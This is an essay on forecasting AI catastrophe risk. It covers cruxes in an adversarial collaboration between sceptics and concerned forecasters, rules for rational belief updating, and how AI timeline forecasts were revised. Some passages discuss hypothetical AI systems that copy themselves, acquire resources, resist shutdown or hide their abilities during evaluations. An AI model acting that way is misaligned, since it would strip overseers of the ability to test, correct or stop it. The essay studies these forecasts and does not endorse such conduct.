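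Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they often consider a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent more significant than one from 15 to 18 percent. In absolute terms, though, their formula gives the second rise about nine times as much weight, so the share of the maximum is the better figure for comparing the two camps.

A question can inform two people without bringing them any closer together. The study's second measure, the value of discrimination, captures this. It starts from the disagreement between two people with forecasts A and B:

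D(A, B) = KL(A, B) + KL(B, A)

VOD = D now − [g × D if yes + (1 − g) × D if no]

Here g is a joint estimate of the chance of a "yes". It is the square root of the product of the two people's odds, converted back into a probability. A positive VOD means the two can expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative one means they can expect to disagree more.

### The best crux: can AI survive on its own?

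The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants answered a short and a long version. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, one of these versions would reduce disagreement most. The next best question came first for only seven pairs.

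The pair with the median result for the long version went by the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance of yes | 15% | 31.5% | |

Their odds of a "yes" are 0.176 and 0.460. The square root of the product is 0.285, which gives a joint probability g of 22.2 percent. By the formula for D, their disagreement is 0.493 now, 0.696 after a "yes" and 0.401 after a "no". Then

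VOD = 0.493 − (0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401) = 0.026

This is 5.3 percent of their present disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap and report an expected reduction of about 1.2 points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives about 1.0 point. Either way, the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would leave about 95 percent of the disagreement in place.

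Even this modest reduction depends on whose probabilities one uses. With Yael's 31.5 percent chance of a "yes", the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2, or 22.7 points, the same as it is now. Blake hardly moves in either case, and Yael can't expect her own estimate to fall on average. The gap shrinks only because the joint estimate includes Blake's lower probability of a "yes". With Blake's probability alone, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points.

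The convergence comes from a "no", which would make Yael less worried. A "yes" would worry both of them more and widen the gap between them in percentage points. It would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, but that sceptic saw only a 1 percent chance of a "yes", while the concerned group's median was 25 percent. If the concerned group is right about that chance, the sceptics would learn far more from this question than they expect. The median value of information for the sceptics is about 120 times higher with the concerned group's probability of a "yes" than with their own. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the two camps could bet on a difference like this.

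Some participants would have moved in surprising directions. Ume, a concerned participant, would have dropped from 60 to 3 percent after a "yes". Ume reasoned that a dangerous AI clever enough to have these abilities would be unlikely to reveal them in a test, so an AI that did reveal them would probably be aligned. Kim, a sceptic, would have risen from 0.02 to 5 percent, because a self-copying AI could work in secret and a single mistake might release it.

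### What would count as a "yes"

The long version had detailed resolution criteria. By 31 December 2030, METR or a project with similar aims must have concluded that leading AI models have all of the following abilities:

- **Replication:** they can draw up detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help.
- **Resources:** they can independently obtain the physical, digital or other resources they need to operate and to copy themselves.
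- **Avoiding shutdown:** they can successfully resist attempts to turn them off while they are running outside a controlled environment.

Models must show these abilities in real conditions or in tests that closely resemble them. The evaluator decides what counts as "effective" by their own standards, and the evidence can come from published research, official project reports or reliable news. If several evaluators disagree, a panel of experts determines the majority view. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, or a similar group, decide which projects qualify.

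The 2026 incidents do not clearly meet these criteria. The July intrusion at Hugging Face is evidence about the second ability, but the outside investigators were reconstructing one incident, not certifying all three abilities. On that evidence, the question remains open in October 2026. It could resolve "yes" at any time, but most of the expected convergence comes from a "no", which isn't possible before the end of 2030.

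Another of the study's questions was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million, after it had sought power in one of several listed ways, such as hacking on its own initiative. This question may be closer to a "yes", but whether the July events count is arguable, because a company can stop a set of test runs without disabling the model behind them. The median concerned participant had given a "yes" a 30 percent chance, and the median sceptic 5 percent. Even a clear "yes" would have left the median sceptic's estimate of the risk at only 0.2 percent.

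Participants had foreseen that the METR question could be answered without settling much. One sceptic pointed out that models might only barely have the three abilities, and that people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards. Another thought safety organisations had strong incentives to announce that a model had met the criteria. Ume had the opposite worry, that evaluators would consider a realistic test too dangerous to run, so a "no" in 2030 might mean only that nobody had run one.

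### Each camp has its own cruxes

Unlike most of the questions, the METR question mattered to both camps. The table gives the median answers for several other questions. Because the medians in a row can come from different people, the two risks do not always average to the group's overall estimate.

| Question, resolving by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
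|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least a 5% chance | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned camp accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
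| An evaluator finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Each camp's most informative question was whether people who reason as it does would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that if people they trust became convinced, convincing evidence must have turned up, and doubt that they simply meant to copy their peers. Participants did not trust the other camp in this way. One sceptic said that if the alignment researchers could not convince him now, he was not sure why he should change his mind when they changed theirs.

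The question about alignment researchers is expected to widen the disagreement between the camps. The median pair for this question were Riley, at 30 percent, and Claire, at 0.0000001 percent. If the researchers became less worried, Riley would fall to 15 percent. If they did not, which both Riley and Claire thought more likely, Riley would rise to 33.8 percent. Claire would not move in either case, so the pair's expected disagreement grows by about 10 percent.

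Besides their peers' opinions, the concerned participants mostly wanted to know about progress on alignment. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology that could kill everybody, and whether AI would seek power in the real world. This fits their reasons for doubt, since many thought killing all humans would be extremely difficult and had seen no demonstration that AI would try.

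Questions about economic growth, a favourite topic in public debate, had no value for the median member of either camp. Neither did questions about rules requiring developers to test AI before release. Both camps thought it mattered whether AI systems with different goals would all seek resources and self-preservation, but they learned nothing from a question about four published examples of this. Some thought such examples were easy to produce, and others did not know who would judge them.

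### Why no question did better

The most obvious explanation is that 2030 is too early. The camps broadly agreed about the distant future. Sceptics gave a median probability of 90 percent, and the concerned 88 percent, that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances that within a thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make life miserable for most people, with medians of 30 percent among sceptics and 40 percent among the concerned.

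The two groups disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned group gave a 35 percent chance of such harm before 2100, and the sceptics gave 7.6 percent. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and a fair chance that society would decide not to deploy powerful AI widely. Because the sceptics' date is so distant, few events before 2030 could be strong evidence against it.

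Arithmetic also limits how far a sceptic at 0.1 percent can expect to move, whatever the question.

Participants could also picture different events when they imagine a question resolving "yes". Someone who expects dangerous AI may read "an AI resists being shut down" and imagine a system holding off a government, while a sceptic imagines a program that technically meets the definition. They would then give different estimates even if both would react the same way to any particular event.

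One question was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by 15 percent in a single year before 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43 percent and the sceptics' was 2 percent, and every concerned participant gave a higher figure than every sceptic. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for risk. Ten of the 22 thought it would mean more risk, eight thought less and four saw no effect.

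Two concerned participants, Vincent and Stella, would have drawn opposite conclusions from an economic boom. Vincent would have raised his forecast to 60 percent, because AI that can transform the economy is probably powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella would have lowered hers to 1 percent. She had noticed that the criteria excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so a "yes" would mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

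The participants may have missed better questions. Rosenberg and colleagues invite readers to propose some, but doubt that any single question could resolve most of a large disagreement, because people who agreed that one early event would settle the matter would probably already disagree less.

Several questions together might change minds more than any one alone. The study tested each crux separately, so it can't show what would happen if three surprising things occurred at once. The institute's related project, called conditional trees, used forecasts from AI experts to arrange questions in branches, where the probability at each branch depends on the answers before it. Participants in the 2023 collaboration considered some cruxes those experts had proposed.

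A simple tree with invented numbers shows the advantage. Suppose a person who puts the risk at 25 percent sees a 30 percent chance that an evaluator will find the three abilities by 2028. Their estimate would rise to 35 percent if the evaluator finds them and fall to about 20.7 percent if not. This question is worth about 2 percent of the maximum. A second question, asked only after a "yes", is whether developers can reliably control the model in independent tests by 2030. If the two answers are equally likely, and the risk would be 15 percent with control and 55 percent without it, the whole tree is worth about 7 percent. The first finding alone was ambiguous, much as it was for Ume and Yael, and the second question resolves part of the ambiguity. However, forecasters must judge increasingly specific combinations of events, which may be harder than judging single ones.

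### The method or the subject?

Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations rarely give up their theories either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, most of them in psychology and economics. About 34 percent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Nobody said the results favoured the opponent's view over their own. Five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough.

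The scholars still valued the experience. Most thought the work was better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them only under particular circumstances. But everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one, so the survey leaves out the collaborations that collapsed. It also relies on what people remember about their own changes of mind. (Philip Tetlock is a co-author of both the survey and the AI study.)

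The small change in views in the AI study is unremarkable given that record. In an ordinary adversarial collaboration, though, the opponents design an experiment, run it and see the results. The 22 participants completed only the first step, because the answers to most of their questions are not due until 2030. They had only arguments and a few weeks of news to go on, and it would have been odd if people who had already thought about AI for years had changed their views much.

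The kind of disagreement matters too. One moderator whom Isch and colleagues interviewed said that both sides usually turned out to be partly right, in different contexts. For example, two theories about human memory can each hold under certain conditions, and experiments can identify those conditions. But whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 has only one answer, so the two camps can't both be partly right in this way.

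The method also relies on people predicting how they would react to future events. Nobody knows whether they can, and the study contains evidence that they can't. The concerned participants often expected their estimates to change little if governments adopted particular AI policies, yet several had cut their estimates substantially within weeks because policymakers were paying more attention. Time to think also made a large difference. One question described two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said they would raise their estimate of the risk to 37 percent if both happened. In the version that allowed an hour, the median was 17 percent, lower than where they started, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

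Each camp had only eleven people, so chance also affected the rankings. Rosenberg and colleagues many times drew new groups of eleven at random from the original participants, allowing repeats, and recalculated the results. The concerned group's top questions kept their places, but much of the order among the sceptics' questions was due to chance.

Better questions and larger groups could correct some of this, but they would probably not remove a deeper difference in how the camps reason. Sceptics argued that extinction needs a long chain of things to go wrong, while the concerned argued that survival needs a long chain of things to go right. Five independent steps with a 60 percent chance each have a combined chance of only 8 percent, so choosing which outcome requires the chain can decide the estimate before anyone looks at evidence about AI. The concerned also gave more weight to theoretical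 arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether they reason like this about everything or only about AI, which would look like special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because precedent favours the other side.

The evidence suggests that the subject, more than the method, explains why the best crux removed only 5 percent of the disagreement, but a single study can't separate the two. Running the same eight-week exercise on a dispute of similar size unrelated to AI would help. If the best crux there also removed only 5 percent, the method would be the more likely cause. The institute could also bring the original participants back in 2030, when they will know most of the answers, and check how far each has moved against the figures they wrote down in 2023.

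## How a forecast should move over time

In the 2023 study, participants said how far each answer would move them, and their two possible estimates had to average to the one they already held. The same rule applies to any forecast over any period. If p is a person's probability today and p′ is their probability after some future evidence, then

p = expected value of p′

The expected value is the average of the possible later probabilities, each weighted by how likely it is. If that average differs from the current probability p, the person already has a reason to change p.

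### How much more worried a sceptic can expect to become

If a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent, the rule allows at most a 10 percent chance that this estimate will ever reach 1 percent. A 15 percent chance would by itself add 0.15 percentage points to the average future estimate, which is more than the sceptic's present estimate. Even 10 percent is possible only if the estimate falls to zero in every other case. If it would otherwise settle at 0.05 percent, the limit is 5.3 percent.

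In general, people should assign at most a 1/x chance to their probability of an event ever growing x-fold. This limit also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who puts doom at 99.99 percent gives survival a 0.01 percent chance. If their estimate of doom fell to 99 percent, their probability of survival would have grown 100-fold, so they should assign at most a 1 percent chance to that ever happening.

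In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median sceptic would have raised their forecast from 0.1 to 1 percent if an evaluator found that AI could survive on its own. This stayed within the limit because the sceptic gave that finding only a 1 percent chance. A sceptic who accepted the concerned group's figure of 25 percent would have to raise their forecast to at least 0.25 percent (25 percent of 1 percent) before any evaluator had found anything.

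So someone who expects to be more worried later should be more worried now. "Expects" here refers to the average of their possible future estimates, which can differ from the direction their estimate is more likely to move. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives an example about GPT-6, which did not exist at the time. Suppose someone sees an 80 percent chance that the model will be frighteningly capable. They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 percent. They will probably become more worried, but they have no reason to go above 42 percent yet, because an 80 percent chance of rising by 8 points balances a 20 percent chance of falling by 32.

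### Carlsmith's mistake

Carlsmith suspects that many people break the rule because they can't feel a distant danger. Before GPT-6 exists, someone might picture a capable version only vaguely, and put the risk at 20 percent if it is capable and 10 percent if it isn't, or 18 percent overall. When a capable GPT-6 arrives, they get scared and raise their estimate to 50 percent. Suppose they had agreed in advance that, if GPT-6 proved capable, they would sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe occurs. They would have valued the ticket at $20 when they made the deal, but at $50 by the time they had to hand it over.

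He thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65 percent, which implies a risk of about 8 percent (5/65) if they did build it. On reflection, he expected to be much more scared than that when he faced machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion. He soon more than doubled his estimate, a change he should have considered less than 50 percent likely under the 1/x limit.

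The limit is especially strict for very low estimates. Carlsmith uses a figure from the philosopher David Thorstad, 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. Anyone with this estimate should think it has at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1 percent. If they think the next model is more likely than not to be impressive, seeing an impressive model can't double their estimate. (Thorstad has since called the figure too generous, and he doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound.) Similarly, if a sceptic is waiting for a paper in a leading scientific journal that has a 10 percent chance of appearing and would raise their estimate to 1 percent, their estimate should already be at least 0.1 percent.

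People who are worried about AI risk can break the rule too. Carlsmith remembers one of them saying in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical ones for comfort. New observations can raise such a person's estimate of the risk but never lower it, so his expected future estimate is higher than his current one.

### When a steady drift is reasonable

A sceptic can reasonably expect to become more worried, even though people usually expect evidence to confirm what they believe. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with an example. A boat is heading down a river, and there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. The passengers will probably see no sign, and their risk will then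 rise to 10 percent, although they still expect to survive.

A sceptic who thinks AGI is likely, and that it carries a small danger nobody can assess beforehand, should likewise expect to grow more worried as AGI approaches, but only to a limited degree. The passengers can plan to go from 8 to 10 percent if no sign appears. If they reach 50 percent instead, something other than the missing sign must have raised their estimate.

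Readers of the essay added examples of forecasts that drift in each direction. Someone who gives catastrophe a 1 percent chance each year until 2050, and none afterwards, will become less worried every year that nothing happens. Someone who thinks AGI would certainly be fatal, but expects progress to stall before then, will become more worried every year that it continues. Another reader cited work by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on financial markets, where interest rate forecasts seem to change predictably. People learning about a slow-moving trend can make the same kind of error for years, and the pattern may be obvious only afterwards. A run of revisions in one direction is therefore a reason to check a forecaster's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the forecaster could have known better.

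A more basic objection is that the rule assumes a person will respond sensibly to the evidence. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will overestimate the chance of a crash once on board, and shouldn't raise their estimate at home to match. Carlsmith accepts this but generally trusts his future self, who will know more. Likewise, if he finds powerful AI less frightening when he sees it, he won't assume that his later self is the biased one.

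The rule also describes an ideal reasoner who has already considered every possible observation, which nobody has. Carlsmith imagines someone badgered into giving a probability that the next US president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, then one in 10⁴⁰, and their questioner accuses them of a change of mind that should have been almost impossible. The accusation is silly, because the person never had a precise probability. A rough estimate of AI risk is more meaningful than that, but the exact size of a very small estimate may not be.

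For the same reason, Carlsmith advises against using the rule to defend an old number. A sceptic who moves from 0.00002 to 20 percent has made a change that their earlier self thought nearly impossible, and the most likely explanation is that the earlier estimate was far too low. Carlsmith sensibly recommends saying "oops" and adopting the better estimate. The rule is therefore more useful for testing a present estimate against one's own expectations than for limiting how fast one corrects it.

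### A test for too much movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the rule into a test that an outsider can apply without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. Because the expected value of p′ is p,

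expected value of (p′ − p)² = p(1 − p) − expected value of p′(1 − p′)

So the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, over a single step or a long series. A person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be growing more certain.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and the probability that both are heads, which starts at 25 percent. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100 percent, a movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

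A forecaster at 20 percent has an uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Their total movement should average 0.16 by the time the question is settled, and less while it is still open, because some uncertainty remains.

A single record can differ greatly from that average without any error. Suppose a forecaster who starts at 20 percent learns the answer all at once. The forecast has a 20 percent chance of jumping to 100 percent, a movement of 0.64, and an 80 percent chance of falling to zero, a movement of 0.04. The average movement is 0.16, but one in five rational forecasters in this position would move four times that much.

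Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement would be suspicious in a single record. Their simplest limit is the starting uncertainty divided by 0.05, and a rational forecaster has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching it. For a forecast that starts at 20 percent, the limit is 3.2, or about 2.2 under a tighter version of their formula. Each ten-point swing adds only 0.01, so reaching even the lower limit would take about 220 of them. A forecaster who reached it would probably be reacting badly to evidence, but the record would not prove it, especially if a critic had picked it out from hundreds of others.

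Too little movement is even harder to detect. Suppose a politician has an even chance of getting through a long campaign without a gaffe, and will win if they do. If no gaffe occurs, a rational observer's probability rises from 50 to 100 percent in tiny steps, and the sum of the squared steps is close to zero. An observer who had stopped paying attention might produce a similar record.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay found a stricter limit for a forecast that repeatedly rises from 20 to 30 percent and falls back. A rational forecaster at 20 percent can give at most a two-thirds chance that the forecast will rise to 30, and at 30 percent, at most a seven-eighths chance that it will fall back to 20. The chance of ten such cycles in a row is at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.5 percent. The ten cycles produce a total movement of only 0.2, far below the general limit, although they leave the forecaster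 no more certain than at the start. The 0.5 percent figure applies only if someone specified the pattern in advance, because most detailed records look improbable afterwards.

The test is much more powerful when it combines many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20 percent more than their gain in certainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

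In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) report that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Most AI news is weak evidence about catastrophe, so forecasters may change their estimates too much after each new model and too little when strong evidence appears. Nobody has yet tested this on a large set of AI risk forecasts.

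The test for probabilities can't be applied directly to dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that no sequence of expected dates is suspicious unless one also knows how uncertain the forecaster was, because a date can move by any number of years, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 100 percent. On average, the squared changes in the expected date should add up to the expected fall in the forecast's variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. If a forecaster's standard deviation starts at five years, the squared changes should add up to at most 25 on average, which allows 25 revisions of one year or one revision of five.

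### When AGI does not arrive

A year without AGI is also evidence. Suppose one model gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving each year and another gives it 2 percent, and a person considers the models equally likely. The probability of three years without AGI is 0.8³, or 0.512, on the fast model and 0.98³, or 0.941, on the slow one. After three such years, the fast model has a probability of

0.512 / (0.512 + 0.941) = 35 percent

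If AGI arrives within the three years, which has a 27 percent chance, the probability of the fast model rises to 89 percent. The weighted average is 0.27 × 89 + 0.73 × 35, or about 50 percent, as the rule requires.

Three years without AGI move the median arrival date back by about nine years. The median is a little over eight years away at the start and about 14 years away three years later. Over the same period, the chance of AGI in the following year falls from 11 to 8.3 percent.

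The size of the shift depends on the shape of the forecast. The fast model has a constant yearly chance of AGI, so someone who is sure of it will always have a median about three years ahead, even though this looks like an excuse. Someone who was certain that AGI would come within ten years, and thought each year equally likely, would see their median move only a year and a half later after three years without AGI. Their chance for the following year would rise from 10 to 14 percent, because fewer years remain.

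Fast progress on intermediate measures can outweigh the absence of AGI. Suppose that, during the same three years, the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months. Assuming AGI had not yet arrived, the person would have given this rate of progress a 60 percent chance on the fast model and 20 percent on the slow one. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds on the fast model rise from 0.54 (0.512/0.941) to 1.63. Its probability is now 62 percent, higher than at the start, and the chance of AGI in the following year is 13 percent.

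Someone who doubts that such tasks measure progress towards AGI might give the doubling a 60 percent chance if the fast model is right and 55 percent if the slow one is. Seeing the doubling would then raise their probability for the fast model only from 35 to 37 percent. Two people can see the same three years of evidence and revise their timelines in opposite directions without either making a mistake.

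### What moved the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full record of its forecast revisions, with reasons for many of them. The record mainly tracks the median date for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. It then moved later, to 2028 in February 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and then moved later, to January 2035.

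The early part of Kokotajlo's record is less precise than it looks. The group worked out the dates 2070 and 2050 from the probabilities he gave for human-level AI by 2040, which were 30 percent in 2018 and 40 percent in early 2020. The next date, 2030, comes from a statement he made in November 2020 about the point of no return, which he said could come before or after AGI. The apparent 20-year shift during 2020 may therefore be partly due to comparing forecasts of two different events.

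Two 20-year moves together add 800 to the sum of squared changes, and the later moves add only about ten. Someone whose standard deviation was 28 years in 2018 should have expected about that much movement, and a forecaster with a median of 2070 and a 30 percent chance before 2040 could easily have been that uncertain. This is only a rough check, because the test applies to averages and the record gives medians.

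The stated reasons for later revisions show what kind of change took place. The "automated coder" in the table is a milestone before AGI, reached when the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

| Revision | Main stated reason | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022: Lifland's AGI median, 2060 to 2050 | AI did much better on two benchmarks than he had forecast | Evidence |
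| February 2025: Kokotajlo's AGI median, 2027 to 2028 | Colleagues' argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work | Argument |
| July 2025: Lifland's AGI median, 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the group's model, and "downlift" | Model and evidence |
| November 2025: Lifland's AGI median, 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model | Model |
| April 2026: Kokotajlo's automated coder median, late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons, and a lower requirement | Evidence, measurement and judgement |
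| Latest update, 2026: slightly earlier | New ways to extrapolate progress | Mainly model, with a clarified definition |

"Downlift" is presumably METR's finding that AI tools slowed programmers down. Even the entry marked "argument" does not reflect argument alone, because Kokotajlo thought a slowdown in one kind of training had probably shaped the intuitions that made him receptive to the argument. Lifland attributes the mid-2024 move in his forecast from 2038 to 2035 at least partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines.

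The press exaggerated how much the group's forecasts moved in 2025. The group says several newspapers compared the year it had considered most likely when it published AI 2027 with a later output of its new model. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year can be well before the median. The new model's website also used Lifland's settings by default, and reporters mistook them for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026.

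In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines instead. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved up to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier, which would put them at roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033.

Only some of the reasons are new evidence, since recently released models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. The rest are METR's revised test suite, which showed a faster trend than the old one, and the group's further analysis of existing results. Together, these reasons led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5.

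Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete at an 80 percent success rate, from three years of a person's work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The trend needs 1.6 fewer doublings to reach the lower requirement, which takes about six months off the forecast at a constant doubling time of four months. That is about a third of his total revision, although the group's full model is more complicated. Opus 4.6 therefore affected his forecast twice, as a point on the trend and as a reason to require less. This is legitimate only if his impression of the model gave him information that its measured time horizon did not.

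The latest update relies less on that requirement. The AI Futures Project now also extrapolates company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, compared with a twofold speed-up at present. At his five-month doubling time, the part of the speed-up above 1 would take 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, which gives May 2028 when counted from August 2026. Requiring a 32-fold speed-up, the figure from the full model, would delay the date by less than four months.

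The three methods gave similar dates, so Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. Their agreement is some evidence, but weaker than agreement between three independent measurements, because the same people chose the settings for all three methods. The group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, though its members tried not to look at the results while choosing the settings. Brendan Halstead, who contributed his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035, and he reduced these to 60 and 80 percent.

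The update also made the dates conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it down. The group's earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some members had in practice been assuming there would be none. The difference could be large. Suppose the chance of a milestone by 2029 is 60 percent at full speed and 10 percent with a government slowdown, and a slowdown has a 30 percent chance. The overall chance is then 45 percent, and a reader who compared the new 60 percent with an earlier 45 percent would wrongly conclude that the forecasters had changed their minds.

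A forecaster can also revise a date without new evidence, definitions or models. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one commenter placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then thought more carefully and said they were closer to Lifland's, admitting that their views were not very stable. The expected-value rule offers little guidance on such changes, because it assumes that people have already worked out what their evidence implies.

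A year of informative evidence can leave a forecaster less certain about when something will happen. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether data from 2026 should reduce its uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive. The group replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily rise. If AI progress seems slower than expected, the remaining probability spreads over more distant years.

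### Writing down the moves in advance

People who disagree about how to respond to evidence can make the disagreement visible by listing possible results and recording how far each would change their minds. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does part of this. It forecasts that Anthropic's prediction will be clearly false by the middle of 2027. It also forecasts that by early 2027, AI will roughly double the speed of research engineering at leading companies and succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. The remaining step is to give a revised probability for each outcome.

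Suppose Anna and Ben each estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and agree to watch for a trial before July 2027 in which AI makes programmers at least three times as fast.

| | AGI by 2030, now | Chance of the result | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 40% | 48% | 18% |
| Ben | 10% | 15% | 14% | 9.3% |

Both plans obey the rule. For Anna, 0.4 × 48 + 0.6 × 18 is 30, and for Ben, 0.15 × 14 + 0.85 × 9.3 is 10. The plans also separate two disagreements that are easy to confuse, one over the starting estimate and the other over how strongly the result would count as evidence. Anna's figures imply that the result is 2.2 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't, and Ben's imply 1.5 times. They can argue about that ratio now, while neither knows which answer will favor their view.

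Writing the plan down can expose a mistake immediately. Suppose a third person is at 20 percent, gives the result a 40 percent chance, and would go to 30 percent if it happened but stay at 20 if it didn't. Their average future estimate is 24 percent, so they should either move to 24 percent now or plan to drop to about 13 percent if the result doesn't happen.

Each of them should also write down the definition and model behind their estimate. If either changes later, they can put the new evidence into the old model and see how much of the revision remains. The 2023 study found that people predict their own reactions badly, so the plan shouldn't bind anyone. But someone whose estimate ends up far from the number they wrote down should be able to name the evidence or argument missing from the list.

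## How much weight another forecaster's view deserves

People can also revise a forecast because someone else disagrees with it. How far they should move depends on how reliably the other person predicts catastrophes. Nobody can check that directly, so people usually judge by the person's record on questions that have already resolved.

### Does early accuracy earn trust on the long question?

The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which preceded the adversarial collaboration. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. From June to October 2022, they made forecasts for the next few years and the rest of the century, and tried to persuade each other. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put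 the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute graded the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred, three of which are scores on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

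| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

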